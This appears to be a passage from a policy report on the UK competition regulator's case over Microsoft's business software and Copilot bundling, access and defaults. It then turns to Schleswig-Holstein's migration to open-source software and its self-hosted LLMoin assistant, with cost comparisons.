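The case covers Microsoft's productivity suite, security software, database software, and operating systems for personal computers and servers. The CMA is considering these as a single "business software ecosystem" because organisations use them together. It estimated that 20 to 30 million people in British organisations used the suite in the 2025 financial year. More than a million businesses and public bodies use the products, according to *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026).

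Initial evidence suggested that Microsoft had held more than 70 percent of the market for several of these products for years, according to Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business*. One competitor, an anonymous provider of AI services (2026), told the CMA that the research firm Gartner put Microsoft 365's share of online office software for organisations at 77 percent. The competitor also said that the British public sector spent £1.9 billion on Microsoft licences in 2024–25 and that 98 percent of English councils used Microsoft's products as standard. Although a competitor chose these figures, the Gartner estimate is consistent with the CMA's own evidence.

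A high market share doesn't prove that customers are locked in, since they may prefer the product. The CMA therefore hired Jigsaw Research to study how Microsoft's British customers choose software, what alternatives they have and whether they could switch, according to the CMA's *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026). The CMA also planned to examine Microsoft's profits. Profits that stayed well above what investors normally require would suggest that competition was not holding down prices, although a better product can also earn high profits for a time.

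In its October proposal, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a strong position in all five areas because customers face barriers to switching. *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the barriers include commercial practices and the advantages of using Microsoft's products together. These barriers resemble the switching cost that lets an incumbent charge more than an equally good competitor.

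A customer that responded as Anonymous 2 described those barriers in its own organisation. It had very large volumes of old files, almost everyone in some parts of the organisation used Teams, and staff used Copilot heavily once they had it. It thought switching could be unrealistic in the short term. The old files are clear evidence of a barrier to switching, because the customer would have to deal with them however good the new suite was. But the heavy use of Copilot may only mean that staff like it.

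The hardest part of the legal test may be the five-year forecast, because AI could weaken Microsoft's position or strengthen it. If officials start their work in ChatGPT or Claude and open Word only to save the result, the office suite becomes less important and easier to replace. But if the best assistant is the one with the fullest access to an organisation's files, email and meetings, Microsoft's position in office software could give it a lead in AI as well. The market share figures cover the period before most offices had a capable assistant, so they can't show which outcome is more likely.

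### Where Copilot fits

In May the CMA counted the Copilot features in Word, Excel, Outlook and similar programs as part of the productivity suite, along with the assistant in the Microsoft 365 Copilot app. It said it would examine how far the case should cover Microsoft's other AI products.

An AI assistant that counts as part of Word can escape the US rules for buying AI through the exemption for common commercial products. In Britain, counting as part of the suite could instead bring the assistant directly under any conduct requirements for the suite. Even if the CMA put Copilot outside the designated activity, it could still try to stop Microsoft from using the suite to favour Copilot.

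AI remains one of the less settled parts of the case. The CMA said in October that it was still assessing whether customers could freely choose AI tools and whether other suppliers had a "level playing field" with Copilot. In earlier cases, it published a roadmap of possible rules with its proposed decision. In June, it had not set a date for setting out its intentions on Microsoft.

In May, the CMA described four broad concerns, but it had not yet decided whether any of them justified a rule. The table applies them to an AI assistant.

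| Concern | Example with an assistant | Kind of rule the CMA might consider |
|---|---|---|
| Extending power into other markets | Microsoft uses its hold on office software to win customers for Copilot | Fair and non-discriminatory prices and functions |
| Technical access | A rival gets slower or less complete access to files than Copilot | Access to the same interfaces on fair terms |
| Bundling | Leaving Copilot out of a package saves the customer very little | A real choice between versions with and without it |
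| Defaults and design | Copilot has a button in Word, while a rival needs several extra steps | Neutral settings and prompts |

### Extending power from the suite to the assistant

The CMA's main example of Microsoft extending its power is still cloud licensing, but the inquiry's three steps also apply to Copilot. Microsoft can disadvantage a rival assistant because it controls access to the files and email in its suite. It also has an incentive to do so, because an agency that found ChatGPT awkward to connect to Microsoft 365 would be more likely to buy Copilot than to move all its email to Google.

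Evidence of harm is harder to find. OpenAI reported more than a million government users in the United States, where Microsoft's suite is also common, so rivals can reach officials who use Microsoft's software. Those users came partly through nearly free offers, so their number is weak evidence of how rivals would do at normal prices. The CMA could impose a conduct requirement without resolving this, because it can act to prevent harm that has not yet happened.

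### Access to an agency's files

To match Copilot, a rival needs access to the agency's documents and email, an up-to-date record of who may open them, and preferably a place on the screen inside Word or Outlook. Programs request these through an application programming interface (API). The CMA is concerned about "asymmetric API access", which would let Microsoft's own products use connections that are unavailable to rivals or available only on worse terms.

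Microsoft charges for usage when third-party agents draw on customers' data through Work IQ, and these charges could become a test of what counts as fair. If a rival's assistant made 200 requests per user per month at an average of one cent each, the charge would be $2 per user per month, or $720,000 for 10,000 users over 36 months. A charge that only covered Microsoft's computing costs could be fair, but one well above those costs would penalize customers for using a competitor.

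A rule that made Microsoft charge Copilot the same price it charges rivals would not necessarily help, because Microsoft would be paying itself. A more useful test would be whether a rival with the same costs as Microsoft could pay the charge, sell at Copilot's price and still break even.

The CMA is also interested in data about how people use the software. Microsoft could learn where millions of users get stuck in Excel and use that to improve Copilot, while a competitor can learn only from its own customers. But sharing this data with rivals would be a poor remedy for government, given the Dutch effort to limit what Microsoft collects from officials. Limiting Microsoft's own use of the data could make competition fairer without creating a new privacy problem.

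Wider access to files also creates security risks, because each new assistant that can read an agency's email is another system attackers might exploit. The CMA accepts that integration can have legitimate security and performance benefits. A sensible rule would let an agency's administrators connect assistants they had approved, without requiring them to admit every company that asked.

### The price of leaving Copilot out

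The CMA wants customers to be able to choose an alternative "without any commercial penalty", including when a vendor adds new tools to an existing package. The closest precedent is the European Commission's case on Teams, Microsoft's program for meetings and messages. Microsoft made legally binding commitments to sell its suites without Teams at suitably lower prices, make Teams work better with competing products, and let customers take their data elsewhere.

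Microsoft had already separated Teams from the suite in 2024, citing customer convenience, according to Channel Dive. It has applied the European commitments worldwide, so British customers benefit from them, but nobody can enforce them in the UK. A British conduct requirement would make such obligations enforceable there. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which gives some large technology companies special duties on defaults and compatibility, covers Microsoft for Windows.

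The Teams case also suggests that unbundling works better when it happens early. A customer whose staff already hold all their meetings in Teams gains little from the right to buy the suite without it. Copilot has been on general sale only since November 2023, and many organisations have licences for just some of their staff, so a rule in 2027 could affect far more first-time buying decisions than unbundling Teams did.

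The price difference between packages with and without Copilot matters more than whether a version without it exists. With E7, Microsoft's top package for companies, leaving Copilot out saves only $12 per user per month at American list prices. Suppose Copilot costs Microsoft $15 per user per month to provide. A rival with the same costs and an equally good assistant would lose $3 per user by charging $12. If the rival also had to pay $2 per user for access to files, the price difference would have to be at least $17 for it to compete without losing money.

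Microsoft could create a $17 difference by cutting the price without Copilot from $87 to $82 or by raising the price of E7 from $99 to $104. Rivals would have the same chance either way, but customers would prefer the price cut. The price rise would cost an organisation with 10,000 users that wanted Copilot an extra $600,000 a year. A rule on price differences therefore has to consider the customers who like the package, and the CMA would need confidential figures on Copilot's costs to set the difference well.

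A lower price for the suite without Microsoft's assistant would help the agency in the first section's example. That agency rightly turned down a better outside assistant because it cost $20 per user per month and the improvement was worth only $15. If Microsoft charged $15 less for the suite without its assistant, the agency would pay only $5 more in total for the suite and the outside assistant than for Microsoft's bundle. It would then gain $10 per user per month by choosing the outside assistant, or $3.6 million for 10,000 users over 36 months.

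Bundling can bring buyers a discount, and it spares a small council from running several competitions and connecting the winners' products. Anonymous 2 described a trade-off between simpler procurement and reduced competition. The CMA also acknowledged the convenience and said any intervention could try to preserve it. That would be possible if Microsoft kept selling the package but priced the smaller version fairly.

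### Defaults set by the vendor

Microsoft decides whether Copilot is on by default for agencies and where its button appears. The CMA worries that such choices can steer people towards the vendor's product even when they could use another. It noted that features that learn from use become more valuable over time, so an early default can have a lasting effect.

In government, an administrator usually decides which AI assistant officials can use. A screen asking each official to pick an assistant, as some phones do with web browsers, would make little sense if the department had approved only one. A more useful rule would require Microsoft to leave a new assistant off until an administrator turns it on, and to let the administrator put an approved rival in the same place on the screen. Microsoft already leaves the in-app assistant off by default for US government customers, so a similar rule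 for British public bodies should be feasible.

Microsoft could fairly reply that a prominent button does not guarantee use. Some participants in the Australian trial forgot Copilot was there. But people who overlook a built-in assistant are even less likely to find one in a separate window.

In a related case under consumer law, the CMA is investigating whether Microsoft misled home users about changes to their subscriptions. From January 2025 Microsoft automatically added Copilot and other features to Personal and Family subscriptions, at first for no extra charge. When a subscription period ended, Microsoft moved customers to a more expensive plan that included those features unless they acted to avoid it, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*. Public bodies can't expect a remedy from that case because they buy under business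 contracts, but they face a similar problem when a feature is added during the term and the price rises at renewal.

### What Microsoft and its critics argue

Microsoft disagrees with the proposed designation. A spokesperson said that all its products, including Copilot, are "open and interoperable" and that customers can use them with competing services at attractive prices. In its June response, Microsoft (2026) said it shared the CMA's aim of giving businesses and public bodies the best products at competitive prices.

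Some evidence supports this. Copilot offers models from two competing suppliers, and a department is free to buy ChatGPT as well. *The £1,100 lock-in* (Adshead, 2026) describes a small firm that was paying for both ChatGPT and Copilot. But that firm's experience also illustrates the critics' point that a customer may be free to add a rival and still have to pay twice, and that "interoperable" does not mean the rival gets the same access as Copilot at the same cost.

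The anonymous AI provider complained that Copilot has better access to work data than its competitors. This complaint is the most relevant to government, because an assistant that can't read the right files is of limited use to an official, however good its model is. The CMA could test the claim by asking Copilot and several rivals the same questions about the same set of files, and recording which documents each could reach and how long it took.

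Many of the organisations pressing for action have something to gain from it. CCIA, the technology trade association that also commented on the Anthropic ruling, told the CMA that its members compete with Microsoft in many of the sectors under investigation. It considered the evidence on cloud licensing the most developed, which may be true, but this is also the part of the case that would most directly help rival cloud companies. The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing (2026) wanted early conduct requirements on licensing, security software and compatibility. These interests do not make the organisations' evidence wrong, since competitors are often the first to notice when a company closes off access.

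The Open Cloud Coalition, which wants the CMA to move faster, estimated a cost to the public sector of £60 million a year, about 3 percent of the £1.9 billion that the public sector reportedly spends on Microsoft licences. The estimate depends heavily on what customers would have paid in a more competitive market, which nobody can observe, and the coalition has an interest in a high figure. The estimate is also a poor guide to the stakes for AI. If a public body missed out on an assistant that saved each official two more minutes a day, the lost time could be worth more than any licensing surcharge.

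Public buyers have less reason to exaggerate in a rival's favour, and some of them know a lot about Microsoft's terms. Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities and colleges, jointly manages the Microsoft agreement for the whole education sector and gave evidence on licensing and adoption. It works with both Microsoft and its competitors. Evidence from such buyers could help the CMA distinguish problems that customers have from complaints by companies that lost a sale.

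### What a remedy would give an agency

If the CMA designates Microsoft and writes effective rules on access, bundling and defaults, a British department could keep Word and Outlook but choose its AI assistant from several suppliers on roughly equal terms. Leaving the suite would still be expensive. Designation would not immediately change existing contracts, so departments that renewed for three years in early 2027 might benefit little from new rules until 2030, unless the CMA applied the rules to current agreements.

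None of the four concerns is about how an assistant behaves. A rule that gives Claude or Gemini the same access as Copilot would not determine which requests they refuse, how accurate they are or when their makers warn customers about a new model. Each company would still decide these things, and the department would choose between the companies.

A choice of assistants could still give a department more influence. If it bought an assistant separately from its office software, it would normally run a competition, and it could make the right to test new versions a condition of the contract. If it bought directly from the company that made the model, it could negotiate with the people who trained the model. The Pentagon persuaded Anthropic to drop most of its restrictions this way, though the dispute showed that a supplier may refuse to drop the rest. Competition helps a buyer get a contract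 term on how the assistant behaves only if at least one good supplier would accept that term, and a small council would probably still get standard terms from all of them.

The CMA might be able to require more disclosure from Microsoft, because one permitted purpose of a conduct requirement is to promote trust and transparency. It has already ordered Google to be more open about how search rankings work. A similar rule for Copilot might require Microsoft to explain the built-in filters, publish error rates or give notice before it changes a model. The CMA did not propose this in May, and it would have to show that the rule was proportionate and related to the designated activity. But it must consult the public before imposing any conduct requirement, so Crown Commercial Service and the departments that ran the Copilot trials could ask for such a rule then.

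## Schleswig-Holstein and others that left Microsoft's suite

New British rules could make it easier to choose a different assistant, but leaving Microsoft's suite would still be expensive. Since 2024, Schleswig-Holstein, a German state of about three million people, has been replacing Microsoft's office programs, email and file sharing with open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and run. In April 2026 it also began piloting an AI assistant that doesn't come from an office suite vendor.

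### The order of the move

Schleswig-Holstein took years to start leaving Microsoft. According to heise online's *Schleswig-Holstein drives forward the widespread use of open source*, its governing coalition set a goal in 2017 of "completely replacing" Microsoft, and the next coalition softened the goal in 2022 but kept the plan. According to The Drop Times' *Schleswig-Holstein Advances Open-Source Migration Across State IT*, the cabinet made LibreOffice, a free office suite, the standard for about 30,000 state employees in April 2024.

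| Function | Microsoft product | Replacement | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and calendars | Exchange and Outlook | Open-Xchange and Thunderbird | Finished in October 2025 |
| Documents and spreadsheets | Office | LibreOffice | Almost 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration by December 2025 |
| Shared files | SharePoint | Nextcloud | In stages, with more than 12,000 users |
| Operating system | Windows | Linux | State Chancellery largely finished by September 2026 |
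| Staff accounts | Active Directory | An open-source directory | No date set in 2024 |

Schleswig-Holstein finished moving its email on 2 October 2025, just after the September target that Dirk Schrödter, the minister for digitalisation, had set in a presentation the year before (Schrödter (2024)). The state moved 41,500 mailboxes and almost 139 million messages and appointments, according to DigitalHub.SH's *OpenSource am Arbeitsplatz*, a presentation that encourages companies to follow the state's example.

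The state put off replacing Windows until late in the process. More than 200 people in the State Chancellery, which runs the head of government's office, now work on Linux, according to s3nnet's *Lesezeichen · Nachfolger von Windows*. They are less than 1 percent of the state's employees, so most officials probably still use Windows.

### What was hard to move

In December 2025, about a fifth of workplaces outside the tax administration still depended on Word or Excel because specialised applications needed them, according to heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft*. The finance ministers of the German states agreed on a separate timetable for the tax administration. Because the 80 percent figure excludes the tax administration, it overstates how much of the whole government has switched.

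DigitalHub.SH lists the hardest cases as Excel macros (small programs inside spreadsheets), Access databases, heavy use of the note-taking program OneNote, and applications built on Microsoft Office. An office may have written a macro years ago to calculate grants, and the person who understood it may have left. Copying the spreadsheet is easy, but someone has to work out what the macro did and rewrite it. An agency that builds its own Copilot agents today may be creating a similar problem for its future staff.

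Officials can also exchange files with colleagues who still have Microsoft Office. The state's chief information officer, Sven Thomsen, told the German computer magazine c't (2025) that this did not always go smoothly but was generally quite feasible.

### Complaints from staff and courts

The email migration caused more than 2,000 reported incidents, about one for every 20 mailboxes. *Digital Sovereignty in Live Operation*, by the IT company ayedo, mentions criticism from parts of the judiciary. In September 2025 Schrödter wrote to the state parliament's finance committee that some press reports had been false or incomplete (Staatskanzlei Schleswig-Holstein, *Migration der Landesverwaltung auf Open-Xchange*, 2025).

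Some complaints were about missing features. The government had acknowledged that its OneNote replacement lacked several features or offered them only in part. A later parliamentary question, published by the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, asked why a list of planned improvements included none for that program.

Kianusch Stender, an opposition member of the state parliament, said that far fewer than 80 percent of employees could work properly with the new programs, even if 80 percent of workplaces had switched on paper. He gave no measurement, but the distinction is fair, because a count of installations doesn't show whether people can do their jobs. A study from October 2026 found that 49 percent of state employees rated the change positively, according to ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026). Some of the other 51 percent may have been neutral rather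 than opposed.

### The cost per employee

The state's ministry said the move would save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and a similar amount in later years. It planned to spend €9 million in 2026 on converting workplaces and developing the software. On these figures, the savings would cover the 2026 investment in about seven months. Schrödter (2026), in *Open Source*, gives the same saving but dates it to 2025.

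€9 million divided among 30,000 employees is €300 each, or €8.33 per user per month over a 36-month contract. By the earlier formula, that is the most an incumbent could overcharge before the buyer would do better to leave. Other sources give different counts. Nextcloud refers to more than 40,000 employees on nearly 25,000 workstations and other devices, while *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig* (Niemeyer, 2026) gives 60,000 computers. Dividing by these counts instead gives between €150 and €360 per employee or device.

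The costs missing from the €9 million figure matter more than the denominator. The figure covers only 2026, after the state had already moved its email. From January to August 2025, the staff who helped colleagues adapt worked more than 16,000 hours. If the state had spent €9 million a year from 2024 to 2026, the total would be €27 million, or €900 per employee, and the licence savings would take almost two years to cover it.

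The budget also leaves out the time officials lost while learning new programs. If each of the 30,000 officials lost ten hours, at an illustrative €40 an hour, the cost would be €12 million, more than the whole 2026 investment. The €15 million saving covers only licences, and the state still has to pay for support, hosting and repairs of the open-source software. If these cost €5 million a year more than before, the net saving would be €10 million a year, and it would take almost four years to recover the €27 million and the €12 million of lost time.

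### A much higher Swiss estimate

A Swiss study of a move to openDesk, an open-source suite from a German government-owned centre, came to a far less encouraging result. The consultancy Eraneos did the study for Digital Administration Switzerland, a body through which the country's governments cooperate on technology. It interviewed staff at two administrations that use Microsoft 365 and sent a shorter questionnaire to five others, according to Netzwoche's *So aufwändig wird die Microsoft-365-Ablösung für Schweizer Verwaltungen* (2026).

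The study put the one-off cost of moving to openDesk at seven to eight times an administration's yearly Microsoft 365 budget. For the larger administration, with 6,000 employees, this was 25 to 30 million Swiss francs, or about 4,200 to 5,000 francs per employee. For the smaller one, with 1,500 employees, it was at least 9 million francs, or 6,000 francs per employee. Even if openDesk cost nothing to run, the larger administration would need seven or eight years of saved Microsoft fees to recover the cost.

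With the assumptions above, including lost time, Schleswig-Holstein's cost would be €1,300 per employee, less than a third of the lower Swiss figure. Scale may explain part of the gap, since a large state can spread the cost of a technical solution over more people. The Swiss figure is also a forecast for a complete replacement, while Schleswig-Holstein has kept Windows and some Office licences for now. The Swiss researchers had no finished migration to measure, and the German ministry has a political interest in a low figure. The true cost of a complete move probably lies between the two, but an independent audit of Schleswig-Holstein's spending since 2024 would be more useful than either estimate.

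The study concluded that a complete replacement was unrealistic in the short term unless politicians accepted extra costs, many more staff and significant gaps in functions. It suggested that administrations consider leaving gradually instead. Schleswig-Holstein has taken this approach, replacing one part at a time and postponing the most difficult applications.

### Munich's return to Windows

Munich's city council chose Linux in 2003, and the city finished moving about 15,000 computers a decade later. In 2017, after a change of mayor, the council voted to return to Windows. Critics blamed the software for poor compatibility and unhappy staff, while its defenders blamed how the city organised its IT. Both explanations are plausible, and they have different implications for Schleswig-Holstein.

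Office programs and web-based tools have improved a great deal since then, which gives the state an advantage if the software was at fault. But the state has some of the same organisational problems. DigitalHub.SH reports that central and local IT departments share responsibility with the public IT provider Dataport and several software companies, and that information often fails to reach employees. The political risk is also similar, because Schrödter has been the project's main advocate and a later government might care less about it.

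Other German states are moving in the same direction. Mecklenburg-Vorpommern plans, with a neighbouring state, to give more than 50,000 employees open-source systems, according to taz's *Digitale Unabhängigkeit* (2026). Deutschlandfunk's *Digitale Souveränität* (2026) reports that Bavaria agreed in November 2026 to work more closely with Schleswig-Holstein on open IT. If several states share the cost of improving the same programs, a reversal by one would do less damage.

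### Price, sanctions and control

Early supporters of Munich's move away from Microsoft often talked about saving money. Schleswig-Holstein's government gives several reasons for leaving, and they would justify different policies. One is rising licence fees, which justify leaving only if the alternative is cheaper over time. A government that leaves for this reason should return if Microsoft offers a low enough price.

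A discount is less likely to satisfy a customer that fears foreign interference. Schrödter points to the US Cloud Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies, including data stored abroad. The International Criminal Court had a more immediate reason to worry. After the United States imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor in 2025, the press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had cut off services to the court. Later that year, the court said it would move to openDesk.

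Denmark's digital ministry announced a move to LibreOffice in 2025, also citing dependence on foreign suppliers. France has developed its own tools for officials, including a document editor and a video-meeting program. Neither government has left Microsoft entirely, and other parts of the Danish government were still assessing Copilot in 2026.

Schrödter's third reason, control, has the most to do with AI. He calls proprietary programs "black boxes" because a government can't check how they work or decide how they develop. He argues that only open source can end this dependence, not contracts or regulation. That goes too far, because the Dutch government used a contract to restrict what Microsoft did with the government's data. But he is right that a contract rarely lets a customer keep running an old version after the vendor has replaced it. He also rejects buying software just because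 it is European, since a proprietary program from a European company would create the same dependence on a different supplier.

### The assistant that replaced Copilot's role

Nextcloud has an optional assistant that administrators can connect to a model of their choice, including one on their own servers. But Schleswig-Holstein chose a separate program, LLMoin, for its AI pilot. Dataport, which several German states jointly own, developed LLMoin for the city-state of Hamburg.

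LLMoin originally relied on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. In June 2025 it ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on Azure servers in Europe, according to Senatskanzlei Hamburg's *Hinweise zur Nachnutzung* (2025). By September it had moved to GPT-4.1, still in Azure, and about 40,000 people in four states were using it (Ministerium für Infrastruktur und Digitales Sachsen-Anhalt's *KI-Assistent startet in Sachsen-Anhalts Landesverwaltung* (2025)). Dataport stored users' data and documents itself, but Microsoft's computers still produced the answers.

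Schleswig-Holstein changed this for its own pilot, which began in April 2026 with 1,000 employees. Its version of LLMoin runs GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The German company IONOS hosted it at first, and the state planned to move it to Dataport's data centre in the summer. Replying to an information request, Land Schleswig-Holstein (2026) said the pilot was still running in July.

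The state can use LLMoin to draft emails, presentations and reports, and to analyse documents. But staff seem to have to upload those documents themselves, since an FAQ for users in Bremen, from the Senator für Finanzen Bremen, includes a question about which data they may upload. That makes LLMoin closer to the free Copilot Chat than to the paid Copilot. Because it doesn't search the whole file store, it can't expose files with badly set permissions, but it is probably also less useful. In the British trade department's diaries, much of the time saved came from meetings, where Copilot could work inside Teams.

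The model's age is another weakness. GPT-OSS-120B was more than a year old by late 2026, and the best commercial assistants had improved a great deal since its release. Dataport can replace it with a newer open-weight model, but has to choose, install and test one.

### What the state can control

| | Microsoft 365 Copilot | LLMoin with a model in Azure | LLMoin with an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
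| Who writes the assistant's instructions | Microsoft | Dataport | Dataport |
| Who decides when the model changes | Microsoft | Dataport, until Microsoft retires the version | Dataport |
| Whether the supplier can withdraw the model | Yes | Yes | No, once Dataport has a copy |
| Who runs the model | Microsoft or a model supplier | Microsoft | IONOS, then Dataport |

Dataport has its own copy of the model, so it can keep the same version for as long as it likes. This avoids the problem Australian officials had when Microsoft released 60 updates during their trial. If Dataport repeats a test after six months and gets worse answers, it knows the model has not changed, so the cause must be its own instructions, software or settings.

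Dataport can also read all the instructions that LLMoin gives the model, and the state can ask to see them. Dataport can test the model on thousands of questions without a vendor's permission or a clause like the one GSA wrote. If the model refuses legitimate questions about crime, for example, it can change the instructions or retrain the model. Retraining needs specialists and may make the model worse at other tasks.

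Although the state controls its copy of the model, nobody can read the weights to find out why the model gave a particular answer. OpenAI did not publish the training data, so the state can't check what the model learned from. The state still depends on the choices OpenAI made during training, but OpenAI can no longer change or withdraw the copy. That would have protected the state in a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic, at least for the model it already had.

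A state that runs its own model can test it, but if it never does, it may know less about its assistant than the Dutch testers learned about Copilot. Hamburg shares 14 documents with other administrations that want to use LLMoin, including its data-protection assessment, a technical description and a user manual, but none is an evaluation of the model's accuracy or bias. Hamburg also warns that its data-protection assessment applies only to its own administration, so each new administration has to redo some of the work.

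An administration can gain much of this control by getting the assistant separately, while keeping Word and Outlook. Local authorities in Schleswig-Holstein, for example, have been able to order LLMoin on discounted terms since July 2026 through their shared IT association (Dataport's *KI für Kommunen in Schleswig-Holstein*). For a council that mainly wants to control its AI, this costs far less than replacing its office suite.

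### Depending on Dataport

Schleswig-Holstein has replaced some of its dependence on Microsoft with dependence on Dataport. If Dataport is slow to fix a fault or charges too much, the state can't easily give the work to someone else, because Dataport runs many of the state's systems and knows how they fit together. As one of Dataport's public owners, the state has a say in how it operates, but has to agree with the other owners. Dataport also has less reason than a private company to fear losing a customer.

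Open source makes this kind of dependence easier to escape. If the state falls out with the company that supports its email software, it can in principle hire another to support the same code, without moving 41,500 mailboxes again. But few companies may be able to do the work, and the state's own modifications would make changing suppliers harder.

The state also becomes partly responsible for maintaining its software. It paid for an accessibility assistant in LibreOffice, which helps people make documents that disabled colleagues can use. All LibreOffice users can benefit from the assistant without sharing its cost, whereas Microsoft spreads such costs over hundreds of millions of users. This is one reason the Swiss study gave for predicting that administrations would need more staff after leaving Microsoft.

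Schrödter, by contrast, argued for more independence after a Microsoft outage in November 2026, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Microsoft-Ausfall zeigt Risiken digitaler Abhängigkeit* (2026). The outage is a good argument against having every public body on one company's servers, but it doesn't show that Dataport's servers fail less often. To show that, the state would have to publish its own record of outages over the same period.

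### Better terms for those who stay

A credible threat to leave can help a government even if it stays. When Munich was considering Linux in 2003, Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, visited the mayor, and the company cut its offer by about a third, according to press reports at the time. The city left anyway, but other customers learned how much Microsoft might lower its price to keep a customer.

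In 2025, as European governments worried about American sanctions, Microsoft promised to go to court against any order to suspend its services to them. That helps governments that have no plans to leave. It is hard to attribute the promise to Schleswig-Holstein, because Microsoft was responding to political tension across the continent. The Dutch government won better terms without replacing its suite.

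Schleswig-Holstein saves about €500 per employee a year by leaving Microsoft's suite. If Mecklenburg-Vorpommern moved its 50,000 employees off the suite on similar terms, Microsoft would lose about €25 million a year. A potential loss of that size gives a state a strong case for a discount. The Swiss administrations have less bargaining power because Microsoft can see from a published study that replacing its suite would cost them as much as seven or eight years of fees.

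An administration may get better terms on AI by threatening to drop only Copilot than by threatening to leave the whole suite, especially if some of its staff already use LLMoin or a similar assistant. It could ask Microsoft for notice of model changes or the right to run its own tests, both of which it would already have with the other assistant.
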